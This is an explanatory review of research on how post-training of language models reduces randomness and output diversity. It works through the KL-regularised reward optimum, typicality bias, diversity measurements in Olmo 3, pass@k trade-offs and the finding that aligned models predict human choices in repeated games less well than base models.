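Predictability is a disadvantage when an opponent can exploit it. West and Potts had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that uses the model's token probabilities to estimate how likely each next move is. If the model's most likely move is rock, the program plays paper. In hide-and-seek, the model picks a hiding place and the program searches the most likely one. The table gives net scores, the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

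| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even random choice | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

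The base model scored best in both games at both sizes, though well below what an even random choice would score. The program always searches the most likely hiding place, so the share of rounds a model loses roughly equals the probability it gives that place. The 70B base model lost 24.5 per cent of rounds and Llama-Instruct lost 69.0 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent for an even choice. In rock-paper-scissors, the post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show.

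West and Potts used chat templates for the post-trained models and plain text for the base model, sometimes with different wording, so part of the gap could come from the prompt. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, removed this confound by fixing the prompt and changing only the weights. They asked models to draw from five stated distributions, including a fair coin and a 70/30 choice, and compared 200 draws with each target. As they moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B from the base model to the tuned one, the average total variation distance rose from 0.198 to 0.459, so a change in weights alone can produce a large effect. Moving the weights another quarter of that distance in the same direction raised it to 0.519.

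### Why reward concentrates probability

Reward training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let p(y) be the probability of answer y under the starting model, π(y) its probability under the model in training, and R(y) its reward. Training then tries to maximise

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / p(y)]

The first term is the average reward. The second is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. Combining the sums gives

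−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (p(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

Now let Z be the sum of p(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all answers. Dividing each of these terms by Z turns them into a probability distribution and changes the total only by a constant. What remains is −β times the KL divergence between π and that distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, so the total is highest when the two are equal:

π*(y) = p(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

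DPO has the same theoretical optimum, with a reward that the preference pairs imply.

Suppose a starting model gives 7 a probability of 0.13, the other ten numbers share 0.87, and 7 earns 0.2 more reward than the rest. With β = 0.05, the advantage multiplies the weight of 7 by exp(0.2/0.05) = exp(4), or about 54.6. Its weight becomes 0.13 × 54.6 = 7.10, against 0.87 for all the others, so its final probability is 7.10/7.97, or about 0.89. The result depends heavily on β:

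| β | Factor exp(0.2/β) | Final probability of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 0.89 |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | 0.9997 |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimal solution to the training objective often concentrates probability on one or a few answers, which is called mode collapse. In those cases, better optimisation or more computing power would only bring the model closer to the collapsed solution. When β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as probable in the optimal solution as another that was equally probable before training.

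*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because no answer's probability ever reaches zero. That is true, but an answer 10⁴³ times less probable than its rival will never appear in practice. The penalty still matters, because maximising reward without it unavoidably collapses the distribution, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley observed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and the penalty can counteract that pressure but not remove it.

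### When equal rewards preserve the base model's proportions

Z cancels when one compares two answers, a and b:

log[π*(a) / π*(b)] = log[p(a) / p(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β

If both answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero and their relative probability does not change, for any β. A grader that gave every integer from 0 to 10 the same score would therefore leave the starting model's mild preference for 7 unchanged.

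GX-Chen and colleagues note that this is a drawback in subjects such as mathematics, where an automatic check often gives every correct answer a reward of 1. If one correct solution starts out a thousand times rarer than another, it will still be a thousand times rarer at the optimum. They propose raising the reward for good answers that have a low probability under the starting model. In the example with β = 0.05, a number half as probable as 7 would need a bonus of 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035, to end up equally probable. In their experiments on language models and chemical models, this correction increased diversity without lowering quality.

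In practice, the proportions can change unless the rewards are very nearly equal, because small differences in reward have a large effect when β is small. A grader that sees one answer at a time also cannot reward an even spread, because a single 7 is just as good a random number as a single 3. If a developer removes the penalty, every way of dividing probability among equally good answers earns the same average reward, so nothing in the objective preserves the original proportions.

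The formula also assumes that the network can reach the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a network that cannot reach it, in a task where answers are either valid or invalid. With a small β, even a slight gain in the share of valid answers outweighs the penalty for any departure from the starting model. Training may then favour a narrow set of valid answers that the network can produce reliably, although all valid answers earn the same reward. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction.

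The starting model in the formula is the model that enters reward training, and it has usually been through SFT already. Equal rewards would preserve its proportions, including any changes SFT made to the base model's proportions.

### The preference for familiar text

Human raters may be one source of unequal rewards. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that preference data contain a typicality bias, meaning that raters favour familiar text even when it is no better. They cite psychological findings that people like things they have met before and tend to think text is truer and better when it is easy to process.

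To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The answer that a base model found more probable tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. They express this as

R(y) = true quality + α log p(y)

and estimate α at 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. Both estimates are well above zero. The test doesn't rule out that the more typical answers were also better in some respect other than correctness, such as clarity.

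Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum raises the base probability to a power:

π*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality / β)

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Typicality bias therefore shifts probability towards the base model's most probable answer. In the earlier example, suppose the ten other numbers each have a probability of 0.087. A power of 10 would then raise the probability of 7 from 0.13 to about 0.85, even though no rater objected to the other numbers.

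This fits the preference for 7 between 0 and 10, but not Ansari's results for 1 to 30. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 never changes which answer is most probable, yet only three of the 15 pairs had the same most probable answer before and after tuning. In Qwen3-1.7B, the base model's most probable answer was 17, with a probability of 0.178. After tuning, 17 had a probability of 0.0004 and the model chose 15 almost every time. The two versions had different prompt formats, which may account for some of the changes, but an effect this large probably needs another explanation.

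SFT is a likely cause, because it changes the proportions before any reward training begins. Jang and colleagues measured the average distance from their five target distributions at each stage of OLMo 2's training. It was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RL. SFT, which uses no reward, accounted for about two fifths of the total increase, and RL for the smallest part. The distance also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral-7B, whose published recipe includes SFT but no preference training. Further pretraining did not increase the distance in Qwen2.5, which went from 0.203 for the base model to 0.168 after trillions more tokens of non-instruction text.

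SFT would make a model's number choices uneven if the example dialogues favour certain numbers. Ansari raised the possibility that post-training data reflect human habits of number choice, but did not test it.

Tuning made Llama-3.1-8B better at drawing from the 70/30 distribution, reducing the distance from 0.15 to 0.02, but worse on the other four targets. The base models were unreliable too, as all three that Jang and colleagues compared with tuned versions failed on both of the uneven five-way distributions.

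### Newer models, code tools and other prompts

Models released up to the first half of 2026 still failed at random choice when they had no outside help. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. When they requested 1,000 numbers one at a time, ten models failed a statistical test on every distribution. When they requested all 1,000 in a single answer, the median model passed on 7 per cent of the distributions and the best on 40 per cent. With so many draws, a model can also fail these tests because of fairly small deviations from the requested distribution.

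The deviations can be large enough to matter, however. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers. The prompt told the model to choose each server with equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit its choices. An attacker who learned the model's habits and struck the server it inspected least often would succeed 96.6 per cent of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 75 per cent if the choice were even. Gu and colleagues also measured the probabilities that two open models, with their reasoning switched off, gave to the digits 0 to 9. Qwen3-8B and OLMo 3 7B Think each assigned a probability of more than 65 per cent to a single digit, while their base versions assigned no more than 14 per cent to any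 digit.

A code tool can solve the problem if it is set up properly. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python, the models called a standard random number function but usually did not set its seed, the starting value from which it computes its output. The environment seems to have fixed the seed, so separate runs kept producing the same number. Telling the models to take the seed from the current time made the draws much more reliable. Gemini 3.0 Pro followed this instruction consistently and Gemini 2.5 less so, but calls made at almost the same moment could still give biased results.

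Putting a fresh random number in the prompt is simpler. Given a number between 0 and 1, the larger Qwen3 models could use it to choose from a list by dividing the interval into equal parts. Models with 4 billion parameters or more passed the statistical test for digits, and those with 8 billion or more also passed for the normal distribution. Ansari likewise recommends an external random number generator. Rescaling the model's probabilities over the valid answers and sampling from those, which Ansari also suggests, would not remove the bias, because the uneven distributions in that study are already rescaled this way.

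Rewording the request has much less effect. GPT-4o answered 7 in 97 per cent of calls when Jang and colleagues asked for a random integer from 1 to 10, and 42 in 78 per cent when the range was 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52 per cent of calls. Eight prompts that asked for one draw at a time, including some that named the bias or required step-by-step reasoning, left the average distance from the target distribution between 0.43 and 0.52. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results from a prompt that takes the model through several steps of arithmetic. That prompt gave the closest fit of the methods compared in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution, though the fit was not necessarily good.

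Asking GPT-4o for the whole distribution, either as a list of sample outcomes or as probabilities, sharply reduced the distance, to 0.03. This is weak evidence that the model has more information than its draws reflect, because the prompt had stated the target and the model could repeat it. Jang and colleagues ran a harder test with 100 opinion-poll questions whose results were not in the prompt. GPT-4o's estimates of how the public had answered differed from the real results by an average distance of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the pooled answers it gave in the role of 100 different respondents. The model therefore had information about the spread of opinion that its single answers did not reflect, which suggests a fault in how it turns information into answers rather than missing knowledge.

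## The range of acceptable answers

A request for a joke about coffee has thousands of acceptable answers. Unlike the integers from 0 to 10, these answers differ in quality and nobody can list them all, so researchers have no ideal distribution to compare a model with. They instead compare the model's output diversity (how much its answers to one prompt differ in meaning or wording) before and after post-training.

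The concern goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post by a researcher writing as janus. It described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 concentrated its probability on fewer outputs than the base model, davinci. Janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the original title, but removed the phrase after learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, so the best-known early example of mode collapse came from supervised fine-tuning. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found that text-davinci-002 had collapsed more than RLHF models, and that some RLHF models spread their probability more widely than base models. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), however, Kirk and colleagues found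 in 2023 that RLHF does reduce diversity, both among answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3 7B, a successor to OLMo 2, along three post-training routes that start from the same base model. The Think route begins with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and continues with DPO and RL. The Instruct route starts from Think's SFT checkpoint and adds a second round of SFT, on about 2.2 million examples that come from a wider range of sources and have no reasoning traces, before its own DPO and RL. The RL-Zero route applies RL directly to the base model, in six versions with different rewards or lengths of training.

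For each prompt in 15 tasks, from summarising news to writing stories, they sampled 16 answers from each model and removed any reasoning trace. A separate embedding model then turned each answer into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The diversity score is

D = 1 − average cosine similarity over all 120 pairs of answers

It is 0 if all 16 answers have the same vector. They also report the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct answers:

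V = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

Here the λ are the eigenvalues of the 16 × 16 similarity table, divided by 16. In the simplest case, the answers within a group are identical and the groups are completely unlike each other, so each nonzero λ is one group's share of the answers. Two groups of eight give V = 2 and D = 0.53. If 15 answers agree and one differs, V is 1.26 and D is 0.125. Both scores use the same similarities, so one doesn't independently confirm the other.

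The table gives the average change in D at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. On school mathematics, it fell to 1.3 in Think, about what 16 answers would give if only one differed from the rest. Sampling temperature explains little of the drop. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at 0.6, below the base model's recommended 1.0, but this reduced the base model's diversity by only 11 per cent.

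On story prompts, the post-trained model told more similar stories than the base model but used more varied wording. A measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while D fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting distinct words and phrases would therefore not have revealed the loss.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths to the training data. Two related teachers write in a narrow range of ways, so a model that imitates them well will too. DPO then had little variety left to remove from Think but plenty to remove from Instruct. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the number of teachers alone, and the two routes also differ in their starting points and use of reasoning traces.

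Before the second round of SFT in the Instruct route, the model had lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity. Afterwards the loss was 38 per cent, so SFT can increase diversity as well as reduce it. This result doesn't establish whether the new examples brought back alternatives that the network still represented or taught them afresh.

RL-Zero's 93 per cent came from runs with no KL penalty. In theory, maximising reward without one should eventually collapse the distribution, but most of these runs seem to have stopped far short of that point. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the six RL-Zero models answered 50 to 61 per cent correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. They kept the base model's variety partly because they had changed so little. Their rewards also had no direct bearing on many of the tasks, such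 as writing stories.

None of the conditions isolates the effect of the chat template. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (Yun et al., 2025), which found that templates themselves reduce diversity, so some of the loss they measured may come from the template.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

Some loss of variety is an improvement. If a base model gives the right number in half its answers to a mathematics problem and various wrong numbers in the rest, training that removes the wrong numbers will lower D without removing any useful answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by recalculating D from only the correct answers, for prompts with at least two of them, so that any remaining drop is a narrowing among correct answers.

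The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model on four tasks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. MBPP and HumanEval test whether it can write short Python programs. The last column, calculated from the scores, is the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

| Task | D, all answers | D, correct answers only | Share of the drop that remains |
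|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues report shares of 83 per cent for IFEval, 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics, 38 per cent for MBPP and less than 10 per cent for HumanEval. Their MBPP figure seems inconsistent with their own scores, which imply 62 per cent for Instruct and 65 per cent for Think. They may have reported the share that disappeared instead of the share that remained.

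On either set of figures, nearly all the variety lost in instruction following was among acceptable answers, while nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval was among failures. The HumanEval result is weak evidence about correct programs, though. The base model solved only 14 per cent of the 164 problems in 16 attempts, while Instruct solved almost all of them, so the base model's score for correct answers rests on at most 23 problems. On MBPP, where the base model did much better, correct programs became clearly more alike in structure after post-training. The average difference between them fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think.

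The narrowing limits how much repeated sampling can improve accuracy. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56 to 80 per cent. In Think it added only 0.4 points, because the first answer was usually right and the other 15 mostly repeated it. Think's high accuracy partly explains the small gain, so a better comparison is between two models that each got about 49 per cent of algebra problems right on the first attempt. An RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were about twice as diverse, gained 15 points from majority voting, while Think with its reasoning switched off gained 7.

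### Stories and contested questions

In creative writing, no program can check whether an answer is correct, and variety is part of what people want. On story prompts, Think and Instruct each lost 63 per cent of the base model's diversity, and the effective number of distinct stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Yet a judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the diversity, and the judge preferred its stories to the base model's about half the time.

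The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, is itself post-trained and may favour the kind of writing that post-training produces. Karouzos and colleagues treat its ratings as supplementary because language models have known limitations as judges of creative and value-laden writing. Still, such a preference alone can't explain a margin of 97 to 3, and a 7-billion-parameter base model probably often fails to write a proper story at all. The post-trained model's stories are better individually but offer fewer ideas across a set of 16. Because the judge compared one pair of stories at a time, its ratings measure only the quality of individual stories.

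Think's losses were among the largest on questions about values and controversial topics, at 78 per cent, and on TruthfulQA, at 79 per cent. For the value questions, Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that judges whether one text contradicts another. Think's answers contradicted each other almost as much as the base model's, scoring 1.04 against 1.09, while Instruct's scored 0.95. A score above 1 means net contradiction. Think may therefore have kept some range of opinion in more uniform language, or it may just be inconsistent. It isn't possible to tell from the study which explanation is right, or which viewpoints disappeared.

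### Whether a prompt can restore the variety

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether writing out a reasoning trace makes answers less diverse. They started each Think model's answer with an empty reasoning block, which makes the model answer directly. They report that this restored no diversity, while accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. They conclude that the loss of diversity is in the weights and "cannot be addressed at inference time alone".

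Their scores don't fully support this. On two of the three summarisation tasks, most of the lost diversity came back, but quality fell sharply. D rose from 0.161 to 0.323 for summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, against 0.279 in the base model. Without reasoning, the share of cases in which the judge preferred the model's summary to a reference summary fell from 38 to 12.5 per cent for Reddit posts and from 98 to 50 per cent for news articles. Much of the recovered diversity could therefore come from bad summaries. On most other tasks D hardly changed, going from 0.051 to 0.052 on GSM8K and from 0.199 to 0.245 on stories.

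Verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, is another way to change the prompt besides removing the reasoning trace. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model still gives its most typical response to any request, but that this response depends on what the user asks for. In their account, a request for one joke gets a stock joke, while a request for several jokes with probabilities gets a varied set, which they expect to resemble the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

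Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models, using a similar diversity score based on embeddings. With an ordinary prompt, diversity fell from 22.5 per cent in the base model to 5.3 per cent after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the DPO model reached about 15 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as recovering 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity, which is the ratio of 15 to 22.5. Verbalized sampling restored about 56 per cent of the diversity lost in training. Across commercial and open models, it increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

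Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for several answers, with or without probabilities. The table gives average diversity scores across models, as percentages.

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Human raters also found that a plain list did nearly as well as the full method for jokes, but they saw a clearer advantage to asking for probabilities in poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a prompt that simply asks for all the answers to questions with many correct ones. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 93 per cent of the correct ones, compared with 78 per cent for the original verbalized sampling prompt.

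Coverage can also overstate how much variety a list restores. Asked to name a US state 100 times, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times and named only two states. With verbalized sampling, it named 20 states in 100 answers, and California came up five times. But Zhang and colleagues collected those answers in five lists of 20, so the model may have given the same 20 states in every list, which would produce the same figures.

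The stated probabilities are better evidence that the model retains information about the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues compared them with how often each state appears as an answer in RedPajama, a public collection of web text that stands in for the undisclosed training data. For GPT-4.1, the KL divergence (0 for a perfect match) was 0.139 with verbalized sampling, 0.438 with a plain list and 0.542 when the model named one state at a time. This was a single easy question, and a model could do well by knowing which states are most famous, without access to its old distribution.

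The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers in separate runs, so the model could not take its other answers into account. Zhang and colleagues usually drew five in one run, where a model can make each new joke differ from the earlier ones, just as the post-trained models avoided repeats when they listed random numbers. Post-training changed the weights in a way that alters the answer a model gives when it gives only one. The model can still produce alternatives when asked for several, so post-training did not erase them. Neither study establishes that these are the same alternatives the base model would have produced.

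### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models often collapse onto the same answer, so using several models is not an easy way to get more variety. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users of language models and compared answers within and between models. The study covered more than 70 models, according to NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that gave it a best paper award. In one test, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the 1,250 answers formed only two main clusters, one around "time is a river" and the other around "time is a weaver".

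KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reported that models from Chinese and American companies gave similar answers and that raising the temperature did not help. When Jiang asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a 50-word story about a colourful toad, it kept naming the toad Ziggy or Pip and including a hungry hawk.

These comparisons between models don't show that post-training caused the similarity. Comparing time to a river is old and common, so base models trained on much the same web text probably do it often too. Post-training could still turn that shared tendency into nearly identical answers. If human raters favour familiar text, as Zhang and colleagues argue, reward training will push each model towards its own most probable answer, and models that start with the same most probable answer will converge on it. Developers who train on the outputs of the same few teacher models would add to the effect.

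Automatic scores may also fail to reveal the problem. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings per answer and compared them with scores from reward models and language models acting as judges. The automatic scores matched human ratings less well when answers were of similar overall quality but people disagreed about them. A range of answers is most useful in those cases, so a developer who trains or evaluates with these scores will tend to undervalue that range.

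### Many attempts at one problem

Variety also matters for problems with a single right answer, because a model that tries different approaches may eventually hit on one that works. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

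Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard problems. On each attempt, a base model has a 0.5 probability of solving an easy problem and a 0.02 probability of solving a hard one. RL raises the probability to 0.95 for easy problems but lowers it to 0.0001 for hard ones, because the successful approach to the hard problems was rare and training concentrated on common approaches. With one attempt per problem, the RL model solves 48 per cent of the problems and the base model 26 per cent. With 256 attempts, the base model solves 99.7 per cent and the RL model 51 per cent.

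In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by RL on automatically checkable rewards, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up with or overtook them as the number of attempts grew, to 256 or more in some tests. Yue and colleagues took this to mean that RL makes a model find known solutions more reliably without extending what it can solve. Models trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces stayed well above the base model even with many attempts, so the crossover is not a general result of post-training.

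The Olmo 3 results provide a partial check with newer models, though only up to 16 attempts. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, followed by the percentage solved in at least one of 16.

| Test | Base | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 20.5 → 50.3 | 42.6 → 63.3 | 51 → 59.7 |
| MBPP | 23.9 → 54.0 | 37.8 → 53.2 | 44.1 → 58.0 |
| HumanEval | 1.6 → 14.0 | 81.2 → 98.2 | 87.7 → 95.7 |
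| TruthfulQA | 10.0 → 28.5 | 8.1 → 19.6 | 8.6 → 19.3 |

On MBPP, Instruct's 14-point lead over the base model disappears by the sixteenth attempt. In geometry, Think's lead shrinks from about 30 points to 9. On TruthfulQA, the base model starts less than 2 points ahead and ends about 9 points ahead. On HumanEval, the base model never comes close to catching up.

The RL-Zero models are the closest match to the ones Yue and colleagues studied, but the base model doesn't clearly overtake them within 16 attempts on any of the three mathematics tests. All six RL-Zero models were still slightly ahead at that point in algebra and geometry, and the results on GSM8K were mixed. Sixteen attempts may be too few for a crossover to appear. The amount of RL also matters a great deal. One RL-Zero model trained on code solved 27 per cent of HumanEval problems in 16 attempts, while a later version trained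 for more steps solved 90 per cent. The crossover Yue and colleagues found therefore describes particular training runs and doesn't set a limit on what longer or better RL can achieve.

Loss of variety can make RL less effective. When a model's attempts at a problem are all alike, they tend to earn the same reward, so the model has little to learn from. *PRISM* (2026) describes a way to prevent this by training a model, before RL begins, to produce several distinct kinds of answer on demand. In mathematics and programming, models prepared this way kept their diversity during RL, while the diversity of models that started from ordinary SFT collapsed.

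## What people do and what they ought to do

Text records both how people behave and how others think they should behave. An advice column may recommend a calm reply to an insulting offer but print letters from people who walked out. Economists and psychologists call accounts of how people should act normative and accounts of how they do act descriptive. A base model has to predict both kinds of text. Post-training favours answers that raters approve of, which could shift a model's predictions about people towards behaviour that people endorse.

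### Predicting moves in repeated games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this on 120 pairs of models. Each pair consists of a base model and a post-trained ("aligned") version from the same developer, and the largest have 72 billion parameters. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four families of games:

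- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round.
- In persuasion, a seller describes a product of uncertain quality to a buyer, who decides whether to buy it, over 20 rounds.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller take turns naming a price, and either can leave for an outside deal.
- The repeated matrix games are ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, or of the Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to match but prefer different options.

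The people all played against language models. In the matrix games they knew this was possible, but in the other three game families nobody told them.

For each decision, the prompt gave the rules, the person's role and the history of the game, and ended with an unfinished data field labelled "decision". Shapira and colleagues took the model's probabilities for the permitted words and rescaled them to add up to 1. If a model gives "accept" 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, its prediction is 0.54/0.90, or a 60 per cent chance of acceptance. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the real decisions, coded as 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. A correlation of 0 means the predictions have no linear relationship to what people did.

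The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The last column shows one pair, Llama-3.1-8B, where the contrast is especially sharp.

| Game | Human decisions | Pairs won by base / post-trained | Llama-3.1-8B correlation, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 / 4 | 0.45 → −0.03 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 / 4 | 0.21 → 0.22 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 / 1 | 0.35 → −0.02 |
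| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 / 13 | 0.41 → −0.15 |

The 235 comparisons are about half of the possible 480. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair from a game if either model gave the permitted words less than 80 per cent of its probability, or if both models had a correlation below 0.3. The second rule excludes Llama-3.1-8B from the persuasion count, for example. With no exclusions, the base models still won, but by 380 to 100 rather than nearly ten to one. Their predictions were only moderately good, with no correlation above 0.51 in any game.

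The base models' lead was larger among bigger models. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation rose from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with 14 billion or more.

### One offer with two histories

The bargaining game shows why history matters. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $10,000, each loses 10 per cent of the value with every round of delay, and there is no limit on rounds. In the standard theory, a player who proposes can expect a share of 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the value that remains after a round, here 0.9. If Bob rejects an offer, he becomes the proposer one round later, so rejecting is worth

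δ/(1 + δ) = 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.474

A rational Bob therefore accepts any offer above about $4,740, whatever happened earlier.

Suppose Alice offers Bob $4,800 in the third round of two separate games. Her first offer was $4,500 in one game and $500 in the other. Under the theory, Bob should accept in both. A real person may well reject the offer in the second game to punish Alice for opening with $500, and a model can predict this only if it takes the earlier offers into account.

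Shapira and colleagues attribute the post-trained models' errors to reward training. At the optimum of that training, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β) (see the discussion of random choice). Suppose the starting model assigns a probability of 0.8 to Bob accepting after the fair opening and 0.4 after the insulting one, and raters' preferences give the cooperative answer 0.2 more reward. With β = 0.1, the odds of acceptance rise by a factor of 7.4 in both games. The probabilities become 0.97 and 0.83, so the gap between the two histories shrinks from 0.40 to 0.14.

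A uniform preference for cooperation can't fully explain the fall in correlation from 0.45 to −0.03, however. The model in this example still ranks the two games correctly, and a model that ranked all the games correctly would keep a clearly positive correlation. Training must also have changed which situations the model associates with refusal. That could happen if raters favour acceptance most strongly in situations where people tend to refuse. Shapira and colleagues did not measure what raters reward or compare the models after each stage of post-training, so the proposed cause remains a hypothesis.

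### Where post-trained models predict better

If post-training had simply made the models worse at prediction, they should have done worse everywhere. They did better in several settings with no history of play:

| Setting | Pairs won by base / post-trained |
|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 / 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 / 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 / 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 / 1 |
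| Persuasion, first round | 23 / 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 / 8 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 / 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 / 62 |

The reversal within bargaining is probably the best evidence against a general loss of ability, because the game and the source of the data stay the same and only the history changes. The first-round leads in negotiation and persuasion are small enough to be due to chance.

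The single-round matrix games, which come from a collection of 2,416 games with about 93,000 human decisions, bear more directly on the proposed cause. For each game, Shapira and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The equilibrium correlated with people's choices at 0.62, so theory describes behaviour fairly well here. It correlated with the post-trained models' predictions at 0.41 on average, and with the base models' predictions at 0.28. A shift towards theory would therefore improve predictions in these games but worsen them in repeated ones.

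This evidence has two weaknesses. The first is that, in the paper's list of results for each model, correlations with human choices in these games range only from −0.13 to 0.16. At those values every pair would have failed the 0.3 filter, yet the paper reports that 71 passed, so either the list or the main result is wrong, or the two rest on different calculations. The second is that the argument uses "normative" in two senses. Shapira and colleagues describe approved behaviour as cooperative and fair, but the equilibrium of a single Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to betray each other, so moving towards equilibrium in that game means moving away from what raters like.

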